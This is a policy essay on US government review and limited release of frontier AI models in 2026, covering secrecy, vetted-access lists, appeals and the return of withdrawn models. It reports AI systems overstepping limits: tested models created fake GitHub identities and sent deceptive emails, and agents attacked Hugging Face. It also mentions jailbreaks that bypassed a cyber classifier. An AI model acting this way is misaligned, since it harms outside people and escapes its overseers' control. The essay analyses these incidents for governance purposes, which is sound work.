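CAISI has published some of its findings, including security weaknesses in open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports while they carried out the president's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He argues in his letter that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses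 away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). At least one American result has come out since then, from a joint test with Britain of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The review framework itself is also secret. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked Trump to release it, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accept that officials may need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details released. They argue that Congress needs the text while it writes its own rules.

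The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and the legal authority behind it under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued in early September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, the group supports rigorous testing but argues that the public should not have to trust the administration blindly. It wants an injunction to stop agencies from withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

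On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. The classification claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in August, when a White House official defended not sharing the framework even though it was unclassified. The claim about internal communications also looks weak if this is the text that officials showed to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

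De Mooy proposes a more useful rule, that secrecy should protect specific technical findings but not the fact that a review took place, how long it took or how it ended. For Heron, the authority could announce that the review lasted 27 days and that the model broke into 11 of 20 simulated networks, against a published threshold of 10. It could also say that security firms may use Heron, but that the chatbot must wait until its classifier passes a retest. It would keep secret the design of the networks and the wording of the requests that got past the classifier.

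The authority should delay publishing some details. If Heron were already on sale, describing the classifier's weakness would help attackers, so the authority could wait to publish that part until Larkfield had fixed the fault. It could also withhold the name of an unannounced model until launch, or until a fixed date if the model never launches.

De Mooy also asks for yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Because there are only a few frontier developers, anonymous totals would hide little, and readers would learn more from a list of named models. The list should show every pause and extension, since an average of 25 days could hide one model that waited for 90. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and proposes a public catalogue of test methods and findings so that people can compare developers. The catalogue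 would have to leave out test questions still in use, or developers could train their models on them.

Officials who prefer secrecy may not publish. De Mooy proposes that the authority then notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of waivers and extensions. If the failures continued, the authority's powers would lapse unless Congress renewed them. That penalty could backfire, because an administration that disliked the gate could end it by failing to file its reports.

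## Who should get access when release is limited?

On 26 June 2026 the US government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5. Nobody could use Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, until 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared the riskier version first because it was going to "trusted partners". An authority that judged only the model would have started with the safer one. Any authority that allows limited access has to judge users too, as Lutnick did.

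### Why some users and not others

An engineer looking for a flaw in a hospital's record system may type the same request as a criminal. A classifier usually has only the text as input, so it has to block both or neither. If the developer knows who is asking, it can turn off the classifier for the engineer alone.

Defenders also need time. By 2 June, the companies using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, by Anthropic's own count (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Dastin's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected other developers to make equally powerful models widely available within 6 to 12 months.

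Every extra user adds some risk of theft. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of having its account stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. The added benefit varies more from one organisation to the next, because a fix by Apple or Microsoft protects a huge number of people, while the two-hundredth member may protect only itself. The order in which organisations join therefore matters a good deal.

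Honest users can also cause harm. In July, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without key cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). They created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, but they still show that vetted users have to contain the model as well as protect their passwords.

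### The developers' programmes

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as healthcare, power and water. Anthropic did not name these organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that entry was by invitation.

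When members upgraded to Mythos 5 a week later, they got a model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for a small number of life scientists, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards on. This design is sensible because each user gets only the dangerous ability that their work requires. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days and logs any human access to it.

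The company also planned to let security organisations apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. On launch day, an Anthropic executive said there was no clear timeline for this, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions further, at first to a small group of testers.

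### The approved-organisation list

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Anthropic's strongest cyber model | Whose decision it was |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic's, but the White House opposed adding about 70 more |
| 2 June | About 200, in more than 15 countries | Anthropic's, after working with the government |
| 12 June | No customers | Anthropic's, in response to the Commerce Department's order |
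| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | The Commerce Department's |
| 1 September (Mythos 5.1) | US organisations only | Unclear |

The government began influencing the list before any formal order. In April it rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials were worried about security. They also thought Anthropic was short of computing capacity and that adding users might limit the government's own access. The second reason is a conflict of interest, because the government was deciding who could use the model while competing with those users for access. A government that needs guaranteed capacity can buy it under a contract.

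Lutnick's letter of 26 June listed the approved organisations in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes its terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to those organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic still needed a licence to give it to anyone else. *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, cites a source who said many of the approved companies already belonged to Glasswing. But the government published no criteria. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded."

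For five days, a company on the list could use Mythos 5 while its competitors could not get even Fable 5. A competitor had no way to find out whether it had been left off because its security was too weak or because an official disliked it.

In July, CNBC reported that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists would both need explicit government approval under Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both accounts could be literally true, since approving a list of customers is different from approving a release, but the distinction would matter little to a company left off the list.

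### Who gets left out

The approved list included many Fortune 500 companies. They protect a lot of people, but so do some organisations that are much less likely to be invited.

Small security firms compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both of which were Glasswing launch partners. If a small firm can't use the same model, it may lose customers for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work. Academic researchers may also be excluded, because they seldom run critical infrastructure and may not have a corporate security team to meet the entry requirements.

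Open-source maintainers are the most worrying omission. A volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies use, and may be the person best placed to fix it. Glasswing includes some nonprofits that produce such code, and Anthropic named maintainers and safety testers among its priorities for the next expansion. But a volunteer working from home will struggle to meet a standard written for a bank. A foundation could get access and run the scans on volunteers' behalf, or the model's developer could offer them a locked-down online workspace.

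Foreign hospitals and banks did not get access because of where they are based. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, but a bank based in Frankfurt could not have been on the 26 June list.

Small organisations sometimes need help fixing flaws more than they need direct access, though. A rural hospital with one technician can do little with 500 newly found flaws in software it didn't write. It needs its supplier to have the model, and it needs help installing the fixes. In Britain, a central government service cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. That kind of help might protect a small agency better than its own access to Mythos would.

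### Is nationality a good test?

| Criterion | Risk it reduces | Who can get past it | Who may lose access unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Open use by foreign intelligence services | American criminals, and spies using an American account | Allied hospitals, banks and researchers |
| Ownership and foreign ties | Companies that a hostile state controls | Firms with hidden owners | Firms with harmless foreign investors |
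| Identity check | Fake accounts and returning banned users | Real people with bad intentions | People without the right documents |
| Stated purpose | Unsuitable uses | Anyone willing to lie | Researchers who can't predict what they will need |
| Security standard | Stolen accounts and findings | Dishonest insiders | Small firms and volunteers |
| Monitoring | Misuse that lasts long enough to notice | Attackers whose requests look like normal work | Users with secrets they can't share |

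An order can easily restrict access by nationality, but the June restrictions also cut off defenders in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives told the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

Lutnick's second letter dropped the nationality test for individuals at approved companies, so their foreign employees could use Mythos 5. That is reasonable, because an Indian engineer in Seattle works under the same security controls as an American colleague. But it is then hard to see why an equally secure company in Sweden should be ineligible.

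According to Semafor, officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A rule about ownership and ties to named governments would address that concern without excluding every organisation in South Korea.

The other criteria work best together. Applicants can easily lie about their purpose, but a stated purpose gives the developer something to check against. If a firm that promised to scan its own code starts probing a bank's network, the developer can suspend it. Monitoring creates a security risk, because 30 days of stored traffic from security teams will contain unfixed flaws and thieves would want it. Anthropic's deletion deadline and access logs are therefore worth copying. Nationality is defensible as a last resort, for countries where a developer can't verify any of the other criteria.

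### The request to test in America first

Unlike defenders, government testers need access because other people rely on their findings. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published results six days after the announcement. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's other outside testers found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

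In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK's AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model (in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

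By then, AISI had already gone without access to one model, Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing two days after Mythos 5.1 launched.

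A short American head start is understandable, because the country that sees a model first can repair its own systems first. But a long one would be a mistake even for the United States. Allied networks run much of the same software, so a flaw found in British systems may also exist in American ones. Britain's AISI also has far more money than America's CAISI, which was to receive about $10 million this year.

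On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the most powerful models before release and was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg described this as a reversal of US policy, but Narayan spoke of having retained access, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Narayan did not list every model, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 is included. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

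Britain regained its position through weeks of lobbying, and most allies have less to bargain with. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the export-control order took it away within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash. In October, Conner still considered it unresolved whether the White House framework forbids sharing models with other governments.

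A statute could treat allied evaluators separately from customers. Evaluators with a secrecy agreement would receive a model on the same day as CAISI, or after a fixed delay of perhaps a week.

### What an access rule should state

The developer should choose the users, under criteria that the authority has approved and published. Officials would then review the rule instead of picking the customers. A workable rule could read as follows:

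1. An organisation is eligible if it defends computer systems, maintains software that others rely on, or does safety research. It must meet a published security standard, alone or through a host such as a foundation. Its country counts against it only if a government on a published list controls it, or if the developer cannot verify its identity and ownership there.
2. Any eligible organisation may apply through a public form, stating who will use the model, for what work, and which safeguards that work requires the developer to remove.
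3. The developer decides within 15 working days and tells the authority. The authority has five more working days to object, and if it is silent, the developer's decision stands.
4. A refusal names the criterion that the applicant failed and what would satisfy it. Neither the developer nor the authority may refuse an applicant for its political views, for competing with an existing user, or to save computing capacity for the government. The applicant may ask someone outside the original decision to review it.
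5. The developer may suspend a user at once if it has evidence of misuse or a stolen account, and must give written reasons within three working days. For smaller faults, the user gets two weeks to correct them. One user's fault is not a reason to cut off the others.
6. Access lasts a year and ends earlier if the user's work changes. The limited stage as a whole also has an end date, which the authority may extend only once and with published reasons.

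The last provision matters because a temporary list can easily become permanent. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, called the June clearance "a practical interim step" that left open how companies could release updated models widely.

In the Heron example, a Norwegian maker of patient-record software could apply to use the model to scan its own code. Larkfield would check the firm's owners and security, then switch off the hacking classifier for four named engineers. If someone used one of their accounts to probe another company, Larkfield would suspend that account and leave the other three active.

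Publishing the names of everyone with access would give thieves a list of targets, which is a fair reason for some secrecy. But secrecy also makes favouritism easier to hide. The authority could publish monthly counts of applications, approvals and refusals by type of organisation and country, give the full list of names to an inspector general, and make the names public when the limited stage ends.

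## How can a decision be challenged?

To contest a decision, a developer has to know that officials have made one, why they made it and what evidence they used. It also needs a reviewer who took no part in the decision, a deadline for that reviewer to answer, and interim relief, meaning some protection against losses while the case runs.

Informal decisions are the hardest to challenge. American courts normally review only "final agency action", a completed decision that has legal effect, and a phone call asking a company to wait may have no legal effect. But officials can't always avoid review by acting informally. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin treated a ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic as final agency action, although Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced it on social media.

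### Must officials listen before they act?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law. A licence usually counts as property once a company holds it. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), an applicant needs a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to the licence, not just a hope of getting it. A statute saying the authority "shall" approve any model that passes published tests would therefore give applicants stronger rights than one saying it "may" do so.

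To decide how much process is required, courts weigh three things under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the burden of delay. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop George Eldridge's disability benefits after an exchange of letters but before any hearing, because he could have a full hearing later.

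Suppose the authority wants to suspend the chatbot version of Heron, the hypothetical model, after a user publishes a way to bypass its classifier. The developer, Larkfield, would lose sales. The risk of a mistake is considerable because a bypass can look worse than it is. Larkfield's engineers could test it within hours, but criminals could use it while the parties dispute the suspension.

The earlier figures allow a rough comparison. With a weak classifier, Heron adds about $147 million a year in expected damage, or $400,000 a day. Waiting three days for a hearing would cost about $1.2 million if the suspension is justified. A mistaken suspension of 19 days would cost about $5 million, at $8 million a month in lost sales and defensive work. Holding a hearing first is worthwhile if it has more than about a one-in-five chance of preventing such a mistake. If officials had evidence of a large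 attack already under way, the expected daily damage would be much higher and they should act at once.

By default, Section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the problem and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw the licence. It makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has almost the same rule.

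Permission to deploy a model would count as a licence, since the federal definition includes approvals. But officials could cite public safety to avoid giving notice in nearly every suspension of a dangerous model. A pre-deployment approval statute should let them skip notice only if they find in writing that serious harm is likely during the notice period. Section 558(c) could not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because export-control law is exempt from it and Fable 5 had no licence for Commerce to withdraw.

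Judges treated government action without a prior hearing differently in two recent rulings on the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designations of Anthropic. These rulings concern government purchasing rather than what a company may release. On 27 August, Judge Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before the penalties began, and that it had shown no urgency that excused its failure to do so.

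A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar claim under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That statute normally requires notice before an agency acts, but an agency head can delay notice for an urgent national security interest. The majority found it enough that the department had promptly told Anthropic what it had done and why, then let the company contest it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

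### Could Anthropic have appealed in June?

A developer can probably appeal a decision, but only to the bureau responsible for the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* allows anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an action of the bureau to appeal to its Under Secretary within 45 days. The rule excludes matters such as regulations, most penalties and requests to leave certain blacklists, but it does not exclude letters like the one Anthropic received on 12 June. The company therefore had until 27 July to appeal. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic is not known to have appealed.

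An appeal would have had little chance. The Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have had to overrule a letter from his own superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government might also have argued that a letter from Lutnick was not an action of BIS. Kessler could have refused a hearing and taken any "reasonable time" to decide. The order would have stayed in force meanwhile unless he agreed to suspend it. He would at least have had to give written reasons.

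De Mooy lists export controls among the fields in which companies already have minimum procedural rights, including an appeal to another authority. But Part 756 provides only for reconsideration inside BIS.

### What if a release counts as speech?

If courts treated a model's release as protected speech, a developer could invoke *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the law allows it. Any restraint before that court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

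Anthropic's draft bill has a similar structure, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. But the Supreme Court sets a lower bar for permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a permit scheme for large park events needed only clear standards and access to the courts. The government could argue that the same bar applies to an approval rule that refuses models only for abilities such as hacking.

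### Evidence that the developer may not see

Officials sometimes rely on intelligence they can't reveal. The leading case on what they then owe the company is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. In 2012, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) explains that the government owed Ralls notice, access to the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it.

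The ruling matters for AI partly because the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. According to Lawfare, the judges would not extend that bar to constitutional claims without a clear sign that Congress had meant to. However, Morgan Lewis points out that Ralls had challenged only the process, not the president's finding of a security threat. Under *Ralls*, Larkfield could demand the unclassified test logs behind a suspension, but not a classified report about who was using the bypass.

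Courts have several ways to deal with the classified part:

| Method | Who sees the secret evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-only review | The judge | Nobody who wants to find mistakes gets to look for them |
| Cleared counsel | The developer's lawyer, if security officials have cleared that person | The lawyer can't ask the client's engineers about it |
| Closed hearing with a special advocate | A cleared lawyer appointed to protect the developer's interests | The advocate usually can't take instructions after seeing it |
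| Unclassified summary | The developer | It may omit the detail that would disprove the claim |

Part 756 permits judge-only review. This is poorly suited to AI cases, because a judge reading a transcript of an attack is unlikely to notice that the testers left a password in the prompt. British courts use special advocates in some national security cases, but even a good advocate would need an engineer with security clearance to explain the evidence.

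Some developers could supply their own cleared staff. According to Lin's order, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance doesn't entitle its staff to see any particular secret, but it makes disclosure to a few of them practical. A start-up facing a 30-day review doesn't have time for such vetting, so the statute could fund a standing pool of cleared lawyers and engineers for any developer to use. It could also require an unclassified summary in every case.

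### Remedies in the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company the right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against it, to see its file, and to be given reasons for the decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) applies these rights to fines on AI model providers. The European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and the answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting documents.

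The provider can see every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see more, including unredacted documents from other companies, if they promise not to share the contents with their client. The Commission must know these advisers' names in advance. Its own internal papers remain confidential. An American approval procedure could use a similar arrangement for trade secrets, which will probably come up more often than state secrets.

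Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul other binding decisions, but must normally do so within two months. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. A judge can do this in urgent cases, but the provider must show serious harm that money couldn't repair later, and lost sales rarely meet that test.

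The same regulation allows the Commission to stop a launch through urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation sets no maximum length for these measures and no special hearing procedure, although the Charter still applies. A provider would have a serious argument that such an order is unlawful, because the Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards, not to give itself a new power.

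### Can a court act in time?

Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits over the Pentagon's designations on 9 March 2026. Seventeen days later, the Northern District of California (2026) granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government. It found that the lack of notice had probably violated Anthropic's rights. On 8 April, 28 days after Anthropic asked, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a war.

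The Washington court took 200 days from filing to judgment, even on a fast schedule. The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. At either court's speed, Anthropic might have won temporary relief a day before the restrictions ended, or been refused it ten days after they ended. A 200-day case would also last longer than the four-month lead that closed models had over open ones in May.

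An approval procedure needs a faster way to challenge decisions than going to court. An independent panel could hear the developer within three days of an emergency suspension and rule within ten, and the suspension would lapse if the panel missed its deadline. The developer could still go to court afterwards.

The form of release should determine what interim relief is available. A judge could let Heron's chatbot stay online during an appeal. Courts should be able to speed up a case about open weights, but they should not order publication of the weights before deciding the case, because nobody could undo the publication.

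### Who else may appeal?

A federal court will hear a challenge only from someone with standing. That means the person has suffered or will soon suffer a real injury, the challenged action caused it, and a ruling could repair it.

Customers can often show this. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June order, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. After Commerce lifted the controls, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for brief disputes that are likely to recur for the same party, and Legion could cite Lutnick's earlier statement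 that he might change the requirements again.

An approval statute shouldn't give every customer a full appeal, since a popular model has millions of customers. It could let them comment on how a suspension takes effect, for example by asking for a week to move hospital software to another model. Users who are refused access under a limited-access programme have a more individual complaint and should be able to have the refusal reviewed.

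Rivals can also have standing, because American courts treat lost sales as an injury. A competitor might rightly object that the authority applied a softer test to Heron than to the competitor's model, or it might only want to delay Heron. The EU deals with a related problem by letting companies that build on a model complain about its provider. If the Commission opens proceedings in response, it must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision.

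Members of the public who think a model is too dangerous would have the most trouble challenging its approval. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who objected to relaxed rules for an abortion drug they did not prescribe had no standing to sue. Someone who fears that Heron will help criminals attack a local hospital would probably lack standing too. The authority would then face lawsuits when it refused a model but hardly any when it approved one, which could make it too lenient.

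Congress can't abolish the injury requirement, but it can give people rights in the agency's own proceedings. Nuclear law requires a hearing on request for anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect. For AI, Congress could let outside researchers submit evidence against an admission and require the authority to answer in writing within 30 days. The authority should also be able to quickly dismiss petitions that contain no new evidence, or opponents could use them to delay every release.

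### Should judges assess the science?

In a 1976 case on lead in petrol, two judges on the appeals court in Washington disagreed about how courts should review an agency's scientific decisions. David Bazelon thought judges, who have no scientific training, should check that the agency had used a fair and open procedure. Harold Leventhal replied that they had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the decision was reasonable. Current law borrows from both views. Courts look for a rational link between the evidence and the decision, but defer heavily to an agency's scientific predictions. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they also decide for themselves what a statute means.

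The Anthropic rulings show how much the depth of review can matter. Judge Lin noticed that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access models already on national security systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington, applying a broader statute, found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A judge can check the date on a memorandum without understanding model training, but a purely procedural review could let officials rely on an untested technical possibility.

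How to divide the work between a judge and a technical panel depends on the dispute. Larkfield's first appeal was about three break-ins in which the testers had left passwords within Heron's reach. A judge can decide whether the published scoring rules exclude such runs. A technical panel should decide whether Heron would have succeeded without the passwords, and it could order a second evaluator to remove them and rerun the three tests. That would probably take less time than having two opposing experts write reports.

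## How does a refused or withdrawn model return?

Fable 5 returned through repair and negotiation, without an appeal. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted its export controls, and customers worldwide could use the model again from the next day. The order of 12 June had given the company little indication of how to get it lifted. It applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Dawn reported that the danger it described was use by foreign military intelligence. Even after engineers repair a classifier, nobody can prove that a spy will never open an account.

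### What Anthropic repaired and promised

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

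The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many, but even a low error rate can affect a lot of work. Suppose a coding service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. A classifier that stops 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else would stop 99 attacks and interrupt about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 50 for each attack stopped.

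CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says CAISI rated them highly. If that rating also covered the old safeguards, it doesn't explain why Commerce lifted the controls when it did. The new classifier doesn't explain the return of Mythos 5 either, because Anthropic's security partners use that model without its cyber safeguards.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government in its post. It will give official testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a shorter list in a letter that Reuters saw. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious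 activity. Commerce may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company fails to meet its commitments.

The public therefore knows the general subjects of these promises, but not most of the detailed terms. Anthropic promised a "significant compute allocation" without giving an amount. Outsiders don't know how CAISI tested the classifier, what score it had to reach, what change in circumstances would bring the controls back, or when the commitments end. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported Lutnick's announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". But Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more of its partners.

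The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as what Anthropic apparently had to accept to get the model back online. Two of them, joint research and early access to future models, may be good policy, but they had little to do with the fault because neither makes Fable 5 harder to jailbreak. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the threat of another shutdown could get in the way of Anthropic's planned sale of shares.

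### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned

Aviation regulators follow a much more explicit procedure. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and cleared it 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, according to FlightGlobal (2020). The agency grounded the aircraft before it had a full list of faults. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes how the agency later worked with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels to identify seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents.

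The FAA had identified the defect and a fix by the time the aircraft returned. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains that a false reading from one sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's new software had to compare two sensors and switch the function off for the rest of the flight if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, install a warning of sensor disagreement, update crew procedures, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft before it returned to service.

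The FAA, rather than Boeing, judged the repair. It audited the software, and a board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification reviewed the changes. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in evaluating crew procedures and pilot training. The FAA published a draft of the directive and received about 230 submissions, including questions from victims' families about the basic design. It published its answers and adjusted two checklists.

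The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) let the aircraft return in stages. The ban ended immediately for newly certified aircraft, which FAA staff would inspect one by one. For US aircraft already in service, it ended when the Federal Register published the directive, and each aircraft needed the repairs before its next flight.

An AI authority could copy most of this, but not the timetable. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by changing one service, whereas airlines had to modify every aircraft. The public had 46 days to comment on the 737 MAX directive, more than twice as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted. An authority could let a repaired model return, then take public comments before making any condition permanent.

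A quick repair is harder to trust, though, because an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, will adapt to it by looking for a variation on the blocked jailbreak. Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence that the repair would stop the next one.

### How OpenAI resumed its own work

Developers also set their own return conditions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the August training pause the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety.

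On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but did not say what alignment evidence had met the August condition. If a condition requires only "more evidence", the developer can decide afterwards how much is enough.

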